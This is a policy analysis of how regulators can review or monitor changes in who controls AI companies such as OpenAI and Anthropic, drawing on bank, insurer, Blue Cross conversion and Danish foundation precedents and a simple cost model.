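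Musk had sought about $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). On 18 May nine jurors unanimously found that he had brought both claims too late, and the judge adopted their advisory finding two days later. According to a Chinese-language legal analysis on Mondaq, the verdict form told the jurors to stop once they had found a claim too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The verdict was therefore not a ruling for or against the restructuring.

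California law gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, longer than Musk had, so a late discovery would harm the state's case less than it harmed his.

Musk asked the judge on 19 May to enter a final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal without waiting for the rest of the case. She had not done so, and he had not appealed, when the Mondaq analysis appeared some time after 10 August. The remaining claims mainly concern competition. Musk and his company xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft harmed rivals by discouraging investors from funding them and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing. The judge has expressed doubt about these claims, citing "fierce competition" in AI, and has sent the whole dispute to mediation. A settlement could end the case without any ruling on OpenAI's mission.

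### Can Washington override the states?

State officials hold some of these tools, including the safety laws and their own consumer-protection laws, but the Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI. A December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The order also created a Department of Justice group to challenge state AI laws in court.

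The dispute is about pre-emption, the principle that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can pre-empt state law, as can an agency if Congress has given it the power, but an executive order cannot do so by itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Without a federal statute, the administration can still argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling made that argument harder by upholding a California rule on the treatment of pigs, even though nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states.

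Supporters of a national standard reasonably complain about duplication. OpenAI could face different orders from judges in Florida, Arkansas and California about the same model, and a small developer would struggle to follow 50 sets of rules. The states' best answer is that the federal government has offered only a voluntary accord in place of their laws. Kris Kobach, the Republican attorney general of Kansas, said his state would not "hold our breath" for federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal. Florida's Republican officials have also acted on their own, so the dispute does not entirely follow party lines.

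The effect of pre-emption on corporate form would depend on how Congress wrote the statute. The proposal that the Senate rejected would have spared many laws that apply to all businesses. A statute with that exception could pre-empt the California, New York and Illinois safety laws but leave charity law, corporate law and ordinary consumer protection in place. Under such a statute, the attorneys general could still have bargained with OpenAI in 2025. A broader statute might also stop Florida from using consumer law to control how a company trains its models.

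The table below ranks the tools roughly from weakest to strongest by their power over changes in who controls an AI company. It includes charity law for comparison.

| Tool | Who holds it | Reveal a change? | Delay it? | Block it? | Use on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody can enforce it directly | No | No | No | Six companies signed in 2026 |
| State safety laws | State officials | Partly, through published frameworks and perhaps ownership filings | No | No | California's law in force since January 2026 |
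| EU AI Act | European Commission | Partly | No | No, but it can order a model's withdrawal | Fining powers since August 2026 |
| Securities disclosure | SEC | Yes | Only a share sale, until the filing is complete | No | SpaceX and Anthropic listings; OpenAI's draft filing |
| Consumer protection | FTC and state attorneys general | Yes, by subpoena | With a court order | Rarely, by settlement or court order | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic; state suits against OpenAI |
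| Private suit | Donors, competitors or stockholders with standing | Yes, through evidence at trial | With a court order | If a judge agrees | Musk's case against OpenAI |
| US merger control | FTC and Department of Justice | To the agencies | Yes, during a waiting period | If a judge agrees | Study of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's partnerships |
| Charity law | State attorneys general | Yes | Yes, by threatening to sue | If a judge agrees | OpenAI's 2025 restructuring |
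| UK and EU merger control | CMA and European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, if another business gains control | Inquiries into Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Foreign-investment review | President and federal committee; British government | To officials | Yes | Yes, for national security | Reported sale of a stake in Rain AI; G42's shares in Cerebras |
| Government special share | The government that holds it | To the holder | Yes | Yes, within the share's terms | ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary |

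## When does prior approval do better than monitoring?

American officials have no general power to refuse a change in who controls an AI company, but they have long had that power over banks and insurers. Several states also require nonprofit hospitals and health insurers to get consent before becoming for-profit companies, and Denmark requires consent when a foundation that owns a company changes its charter. Records from these regimes show how long approval takes, what it costs and how often officials refuse. Some regulators approved conversions carelessly and then tried to recover the loss, and those cases are evidence of what happens without a proper review.

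### Banks and insurers

The Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 requires a buyer to give a bank's federal regulator at least 60 days' written notice before taking control, according to *Notice of Acquisition of Control* (2019) from the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits. The rule also covers people who act "in concert", so a group cannot avoid it by splitting a controlling stake among its members.

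The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, applies the same period to the parent companies of banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Bank Holding Company*, a deal can go ahead if the agency neither refuses it nor extends the period within 60 days. The Federal Reserve says it will refuse deals that are "likely to have serious harmful effects" and intends to keep delays short. If it refuses, it must send the buyer its reasons in writing within three days, and the buyer can ask for a hearing and then go to court. Refusals appear to be rare, partly because applicants who expect one tend to withdraw.

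Like the broadcasting rule, the banking rule would probably have covered Anthropic's founders, who pooled their votes. But a bank regulator can check whether a buyer is solvent, has a criminal record or has run a bank before, while there are no agreed criteria for judging the people who control an AI developer.

State insurance commissioners have a similar power. Maryland's commissioner has 60 days, which can be extended, to refuse a takeover of an insurer. The grounds include a buyer whose finances could endanger the insurer, plans that would be unfair to policyholders, and new managers who lack competence, experience or integrity. A straightforward case can move quickly. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas City announced an affiliation with the insurer Highmark in December 2025, and Missouri's regulator approved it on 17 March 2026, according to Highmark (2026).

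### Nonprofit hospitals and Blue Cross plans

California's attorney general can refuse the sale of a nonprofit hospital, a stronger power than the same office had over OpenAI. The sale needs the attorney general's written consent, and the office generally has 90 days to decide, with a possible 45-day extension. In 2011 Kamala Harris, then attorney general, refused to let Prime Healthcare, a for-profit chain, buy a nonprofit hospital in Victorville. In 2015 she allowed Prime to buy six Catholic hospitals on condition that it kept services open for years, and Prime abandoned the purchase.

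The best-documented cases concern Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, health insurers that communities set up as nonprofits from 1929. Their national association first let members become for-profit companies in 1994, and state regulators allowed the conversions for most of the next decade. Kansas refused a sale in February 2002, Maryland refused one in 2003, and Washington and Alaska refused another in 2004. North Carolina's plan withdrew its proposal in 2003, after experts predicted higher premiums and reporters learned that the company had created a "grassroots" group supporting the conversion. These events come from *Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2013), a history by Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that campaigned against several of the conversions. Its dates and sums are still useful, but it consistently presents a refusal as a success.

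Officials attach conditions more often than they refuse approval. Delaware's commissioner put 49 conditions on an affiliation between the state's Blue Cross plan and Highmark in 2011 (Cornejo, 2011, *Delaware Commissioner OKs Blues-Highmark Affiliation*). Montana approved the purchase of its Blue Cross plan with conditions in 2013 (Dennison, 2013, *Insurance commissioner OKs Blue Cross buyout*). New Jersey's plan accepted 11 conditions when it reorganised, and promised to pay the state $1.25 billion over 25 years (InsuranceNewsNet, *Blue Cross reorganizations in N.C., N.J. prompt fears on premiums, service*). Someone then has to keep checking that the conditions are met.

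### How Maryland refused CareFirst

CareFirst ran the Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and Washington, DC. In January 2002 it applied to become a for-profit company and sell itself for $1.3 billion to WellPoint, which had grown out of the conversion of Blue Cross of California. All three jurisdictions had to agree.

Maryland's law covered more than a formal conversion. A sale of substantial assets to a for-profit company, a transfer of control or governance to one, or a public offering of shares would also have required consent. The insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, could approve the deal only if he found it in the public interest, and the law defined part of that phrase. The parties had to take appropriate steps to:

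- safeguard the value of assets held for the public;
- ensure that the fair value of those assets went to a state health foundation;
- keep any of that value from reaching CareFirst's directors and officers;
- ensure that directors and officers gained nothing else from the deal, except pay for continuing to work for the buyer.

Larsen also had to consider the board's diligence, conflicts of interest and the effect on patients. The Maryland Insurance Administration (2003), the agency he led, took more than 100 hours of testimony, requested and reviewed over 85,000 pages and obtained ten expert reports. The law let him charge WellPoint for the experts.

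He refused the application on 5 March 2003, almost 14 months after receiving it. WellPoint had by then raised its price to $1.37 billion, but independent valuations put the company at $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion, according to the Maryland General Assembly, the state legislature. CareFirst's board had not obtained a valuation before asking for bids. The investment bank that advised the board that the price was fair stood to earn about $13 million, most of which depended on the bank reaching that conclusion.

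The clearest evidence came from the executives' bonuses, which would have totaled more than $68 million under the original terms. When the companies changed those terms under pressure from regulators and legislators, WellPoint raised its offer by a similar amount. The bonuses would therefore have come out of money owed to the public, and probably nobody would have proved this without a review that could stop the sale.

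Prior approval required the applicant to prove that its deal met the test. CareFirst's experts and the state's disagreed about whether the remaining bonuses were reasonable, so the agency wrote in its report that "in a battle of the experts, CareFirst necessarily loses". WellPoint also withheld information about its pricing, which prevented the agency from judging the effect on patients but did not speed up the deal. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, by contrast, Rob Bonta has to prove his own allegations.

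Larsen's refusal lasted. The legislature ratified it by statute, declared that keeping CareFirst a nonprofit was in Marylanders' interest (Maryland General Assembly, *Session Laws, 2003*, 2003), and banned another conversion attempt for five years (American Medical News, 2006). WellPoint decided not to appeal (ThinkAdvisor, *WellPoint Gives Up on CareFirst Deal*, 2003). Community Catalyst, an advocacy group that followed these conversions, called the decision an important precedent after nearly a decade of conversions across the country (*Analyzing the CareFirst Decision*, 2003).

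The refusal was probably correct. CareFirst had argued that it could not raise enough capital as a nonprofit, much as OpenAI argued in 2024. Larsen's experts found that CareFirst could pay for the investment it needed, and it has remained a nonprofit insurer.

The case also shows two drawbacks of approval. CareFirst's chief executive said the company was relying on the regulators to ensure a fair price, so the prospect of a review seems to have made the board less careful. The review also took a long time, leaving the company's ownership undecided for 14 months. Premera, the Blue Cross plan in Washington and Alaska, applied in September 2002 and was refused 22 months later, after a hearing with 41 witnesses. By then it had spent more than $31 million on the attempt, according to Consumer Reports' *Not in the Public Interest* (2013), and Washington's commissioner noted that the spending had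 weakened its finances. Alaska's director accepted that the proposal had "a potential for significant benefits" (Alaska Division of Insurance's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Final Order*) but refused it in that form and told Premera what a new application would need.

### What officials recovered when they acted late

In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, and regulators at first approved this without requiring any contribution to charity. They later decided that they had failed to protect the nonprofit's assets. The company offered $100 million, but after long negotiations it gave two health foundations assets worth more than $3.2 billion. The regulators recovered nearly everything because the company still existed, had grown and could pay.

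In 1996, Nevada's regulators approved a merger between their state's plan and Colorado's without valuing the Nevada plan. The public learned of the merger two weeks later, on the day the merged company applied to become for-profit. Colorado now had jurisdiction over the conversion, and Nevada's regulators could not join the proceedings. When the conversion went through in 1999, Colorado received $155 million for charity and Nevada received $1.5 million.

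Georgia approved a health plan's conversion to a for-profit company in 1996 without considering whether the plan owed anything to charity. Nine consumer groups sued the following year, and the settlement eventually put $124 million into a health foundation. That settlement depended on private groups with the money and the legal right to sue, which people affected by an AI company's restructuring may not have.

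In all three states the loss was money, which a later payment can replace. The harm would have been harder to undo if premiums had risen or patients had lost cover in the meantime.

### Denmark's company-owning foundations

Denmark's system is the closest example of what an approval rule for the OpenAI Foundation might look like. Foundations there own large businesses, including Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Laws Governing Foundations in Denmark* describes public supervision meant to ensure that the foundation is managed responsibly.

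Foundations need approval from the Danish Business Authority, a government agency, before they amend their charters, dissolve, or make decisions that could endanger the foundation or its compliance with its charter. The test is stricter for more serious changes. Under the prevailing view among scholars, a foundation may change its purpose only if the old one has become impossible or there are compelling reasons, while most other amendments need only be appropriate. Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen (2024), in *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe*, note that some scholars would accept good reasons, rather than compelling ones, for a change of purpose.

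The agency can also replace board members who break the law. Founders and their families may not hold a majority of the board, and members may not take part in decisions about their own agreements with the foundation. Applied to OpenAI, though, the Danish rules might still let a director who sits on the boards of both the foundation and its company have a say on business between them, unless the director had a significant personal interest that conflicted with the foundation's.

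The Danish system depends on a legal rule that American company law lacks. A Danish foundation has no owners, and its founder gives up the assets irrevocably, so when the agency refuses a change, it protects a purpose that nobody has a right to abandon. OpenAI's nonprofit fits that description fairly well, but Anthropic's Trust does not, since its own terms let shareholders end it. The idea is attracting interest outside Denmark. The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundations Model Law* is a draft statute for foundations that own companies, with provisions on amendment, dissolution and a supervising authority.

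The table compares the regimes.

| Regime | What needs consent | Time limit | Test | Known refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Taking control, alone or as a group | 60 days, extendable; silence allows the deal | Likely serious harm | Apparently rare; no complete public count |
| Maryland insurers | Taking control of an insurer | 60 days, extendable | Solvency, competition, fairness, the buyer's integrity | No public count |
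| Maryland nonprofit health insurers | Conversion, large sale, public offering or transfer of control | 60 days after evidence closes, plus up to 120 | Public interest, with four fixed requirements | CareFirst, 2003 |
| California nonprofit hospitals | Sale or transfer of control | 90 days, plus up to 45 | Fair terms and the effect on local health care | Victorville, 2011 |
| Danish company-owning foundations | Charter changes, risky decisions, dissolution | No general limit appears to apply | Compelling reasons to change purpose; weaker tests for other changes | No public count |

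Officials refuse few applications in any of these regimes, but counting refusals understates the regimes' effect. The hospital study by Herpfer and colleagues linked approval rules, but not notice or later monitoring, to fewer conversions, presumably because some hospitals expected to be refused and never applied.

### Proposals for AI, and the fate of AB 501

Most proposals for prior approval in AI concern models. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the development of models above a certain level of capability. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework that September. Congress has not created such a licence. If it did, the licensing agency could also review changes in who controls a licence holder, as the Federal Communications Commission does with broadcasters.

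California's AB 501 was a rare attempt to legislate directly on an AI company's corporate form. Diane Papan, a Democratic assemblymember, filed it on 24 March 2025, while the attorneys general were still reviewing OpenAI's plans. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), it covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five-year period, without naming OpenAI. It would have barred them from becoming business corporations or PBCs, or from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total.

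AB 501 would not have applied to Anthropic, xAI, Google or Meta, because they were not nonprofits. It was also closer to a ban than to an approval regime, because no official could have approved a conversion, even one that protected the mission and paid a fair price. The bill would surely have blocked OpenAI's December 2024 plan if a court had treated that plan as a covered sale. Its effect on the October 2025 recapitalization is less clear, since the nonprofit remained a nonprofit and kept control.

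Its supporters included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who both signed a petition for it. The bill lasted ten days in that form. On 3 April Papan amended it without announcement to deal only with aircraft liens, which are creditors' claims on planes (Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025)). Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who had also signed the petition, confirmed with sources that this was no clerical error (*Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*). He also passed on a rumour of lobbying, but the reason for the change has not been publicly established.

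AB 501 eventually became law, but by then it dealt with lawsuits, liens and other claims that people file against property, and had nothing to do with nonprofits. The assembly passed the final version by 78 votes to none on 24 August 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB501*, 2026). California's Secretary of State added it to the year's statutes as Chapter 505 on 27 September (CalMatters, *AB 501*, 2026).

### A simple model of the choice

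In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared making people pay for harm after they cause it with regulating what they do beforehand. He argued that regulation has the advantage when officials know more about a risk than the people who create it, when those people could not pay for the harm, and when they might escape being sued. Liability usually costs less to administer, because the legal system only has to act when something goes wrong. Shavell concluded that the two often work best together.

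The model below is this report's own adaptation of his reasoning to changes of corporate control. It compares the expected cost to society of reviewing each change in advance with that of monitoring changes and acting later. The numbers are invented and could be in any unit, such as billions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a change is harmful | 0.1 |
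| L | Loss if a harmful change goes ahead and nobody repairs it | 100 |
| a | Chance that a review catches and stops a harmful change | 0.6 |
| m | Chance that monitoring catches a harmful change later | 0.7 |
| r | Share of the loss that officials can then recover | Varies |
| D | Cost of reviewing a change, including delay | 1 |
| C | Cost of monitoring a change | 0.2 |
| b | Chance that a review wrongly blocks a harmless change | 0.1 |
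| B | Cost of wrongly blocking a harmless change | 10 |

With prior approval, society bears the harm from changes that the reviewer misses, the cost of the review, and the cost of wrong refusals:

q(1 − a)L + D + (1 − q)bB

With monitoring, it bears the cost of monitoring and whatever part of the loss officials fail to recover. They recover something only if they notice the harm and can still repair it, so the expected share recovered is m times r:

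q(1 − mr)L + C

Approval is therefore better when:

qL(a − mr) > (D − C) + (1 − q)bB

The left side is the extra harm that approval prevents, and the right side is the extra expense of its review over monitoring plus the harm from wrong refusals. With the invented numbers, the right side is 0.8 + 0.9, or 1.7. If officials can recover half the loss, the left side is 10 × (0.6 − 0.35), or 2.5, and approval does better. If they can recover 80%, the left side falls to 0.4 and monitoring does better. The two do equally well at about r = 0.61.

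| Share of loss recoverable (r) | Total cost with approval | Total cost with monitoring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 10.2 | Approval |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 6.7 | Approval |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 5.9 | About equal |
| 0.8 | 5.9 | 4.6 | Monitoring |

The answer is quite sensitive to the other numbers. At r = 0.5, prior approval does better than monitoring only if more than about 7% of changes are harmful, and only if reviewers wrongly block fewer than about 19% of harmless ones. A regulator who sees mostly routine amendments, or who refuses whenever in doubt, would do more harm than good.

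A larger loss generally favours approval. If L were 1,000, approval would do better than monitoring even at r = 0.8, and monitoring would do better only above about r = 0.83. But if m times r exceeds a, officials can expect to repair a larger share of the harm later than a reviewer could prevent, and monitoring does better however large the loss. A larger loss also does not strengthen the case for approval if the regulator cannot tell good changes from bad ones.

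The Blue Cross cases suggest that r can vary widely. It was close to 1 in California, where the company handed over all its assets, and close to 0 in Nevada. For deaths, r is 0, because a court can award damages but cannot undo a death.

The model takes q as fixed, but the prospect of refusal deters some harmful proposals, as does a credible threat of punishment under monitoring. Shavell's own analysis does let people change their behaviour in response to the rules. The model also assumes an honest reviewer. New Mexico's insurance superintendent appointed himself to the board of the foundation created by his state's Blue Cross conversion, became its chairman, and later awarded a state contract to a bank that had given the foundation $124,000. When officials use an approval power for their own ends, as with the promises about news coverage in the Paramount merger, a falls, b rises, and the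 abuse adds harm that the formula does not count.

### If Anthropic dissolved its Trust

Suppose all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders agreed to dissolve Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The chance that this would be harmful is hard to estimate, but it is probably higher than for an ordinary amendment. The founders can usually get their way without dissolving the Trust, so they would be most likely to do it after a serious dispute with the trustees.

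Monitoring would almost certainly catch the change, since a listed company must disclose it, so m is close to 1. But r could be close to 0, because no official could order Anthropic to recreate the Trust, and nobody could undo the consequences of a dangerous release that the trustees might have prevented. Investors, journalists and users would know what had happened but could do little about it, which favours requiring prior approval.

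The argument is weakest on the size of the loss. If the trustees cannot win a dispute with the founders, dissolving the Trust removes little protection. It would remove more if the trustees could embarrass or delay the founders, or if the trustees gained real power after some founders left.

A reviewer would also struggle to judge the change, because they would have to predict how Anthropic would behave without trustees, and no existing law supplies a test. There could also be good reasons to end the Trust. For instance, the trustees, who choose their own successors, might have become careless or partisan, and blocking the change would keep them in place. It would be easier to judge whether Anthropic had replaced the Trust with a safeguard at least as independent of the founders and investors. On these assumptions, a consent rule limited to that question would work better than monitoring,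 but a general power to decide what was best for Anthropic might not.

### If the OpenAI Foundation gave up its Class N shares

If the OpenAI Foundation gave up its Class N shares, it would lose control of the PBC, which could be a large loss. The decision would also deserve suspicion, because most of the Foundation's directors sit on the PBC's board.

Officials would be better placed to review this change than to review the end of Anthropic's Trust. Attorneys general already supervise the Foundation, meet with it regularly, and can judge its decisions against a stated charitable purpose. Regulators used the same kind of test to find that CareFirst's board had neglected its mission. A wrong refusal would also probably do only modest harm, since investors have kept funding OpenAI with the Foundation in control.

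Officials could recover money much more easily than control. If the Foundation had sold its control too cheaply, a later settlement could make up the difference, as it did in California. A judge might cancel the transfer of control within weeks of the sale, but would hesitate after the company had gone public and thousands of investors had bought shares on the new terms.

The Foundation's duty to give California 21 days' notice improves on simple monitoring, but the attorney general would still have to prove a breach in court. Under an approval rule like Maryland's, the Foundation would have to show that the surrender served its mission, and it could not proceed until it had approval. Under the model, approval is better here unless courts would reliably freeze the transfer quickly.

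### Designs between approval and monitoring

A waiting period can provide much of the benefit of approval at a lower cost. Suppose advance notice, with a right to ask a judge for a freeze, raised the recoverable share in the example from 0.5 to 0.8 and the cost of monitoring from 0.2 to 0.5. The total cost would be 4.9, compared with 5.9 for approval and 6.7 for monitoring without notice. The gain comes entirely from acting early, so it disappears if the period is too short to investigate or if the official has no legal ground to sue.

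During the CareFirst review, the District of Columbia extended its deadline for decisions on conversions from 30 days to 120. That suggests 21 days is too short for a contested case, though it may suit a simple one. Regulators can start with a short period and extend it when they have specific questions, as bank regulators do. The period should start only when the company has supplied the necessary documents, but there should also be a final deadline, because officials could otherwise delay a decision indefinitely by asking for more. Maryland's deadline ran from the close of the evidence, a date the agency largely controlled.

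Lawmakers must also decide what happens if the official does nothing. Under the banking rule, the deal goes ahead, which protects companies from officials who neglect or stall a case. Treating silence as a refusal would protect the public from changes that an overworked agency hasn't reviewed, but it would also let officials easily block a change without explaining why. For AI companies, silence could count as consent to most changes and as refusal of a short list of serious ones.

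Limiting approval to changes that are hard to reverse would follow from the model, since those changes have a low r, but defining them is difficult. On paper, a company that drops its public benefit status can restore it by the same vote, but the people who gained from dropping it would control that vote. A change is practically irreversible when it removes the only body that would object, or when it gives new rights to outsiders who paid for them. Dissolving a trust, giving up a controlling nonprofit share and issuing founders a permanent majority of the votes would all qualify. Adding an independent director, moving a headquarters or selling ordinary shares would usually need only notice. Denmark makes this distinction in practice by applying a stricter test to changes in a foundation's purpose.

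Size thresholds exempt small companies from a process they cannot afford. In the model, the possible loss and the cost of a wrong refusal both grow with the company, while the cost of a review changes much less. For a company half the size of the one in the example, with half as much at stake in both respects and the same review cost, approval and monitoring would be equally good at r = 0.5. For smaller companies at the same r, monitoring would be better.

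A revenue threshold, like the one in AB 501, can miss a young developer that trains a powerful model before it earns much. California's frontier safety law has the same gap because its main duties apply only to companies that exceed both a revenue threshold and a computing power threshold. Founders also often settle who controls a company while it is still small. xAI dropped its benefit status about 14 months after its founding, and Anthropic's investors agreed to the terms for overriding its Trust years before the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A rule that covered only changes made after a company crossed the threshold would leave such arrangements untouched. Regulators could instead require a company to file its full control terms when it crosses the threshold, and to get consent only for serious changes after that.
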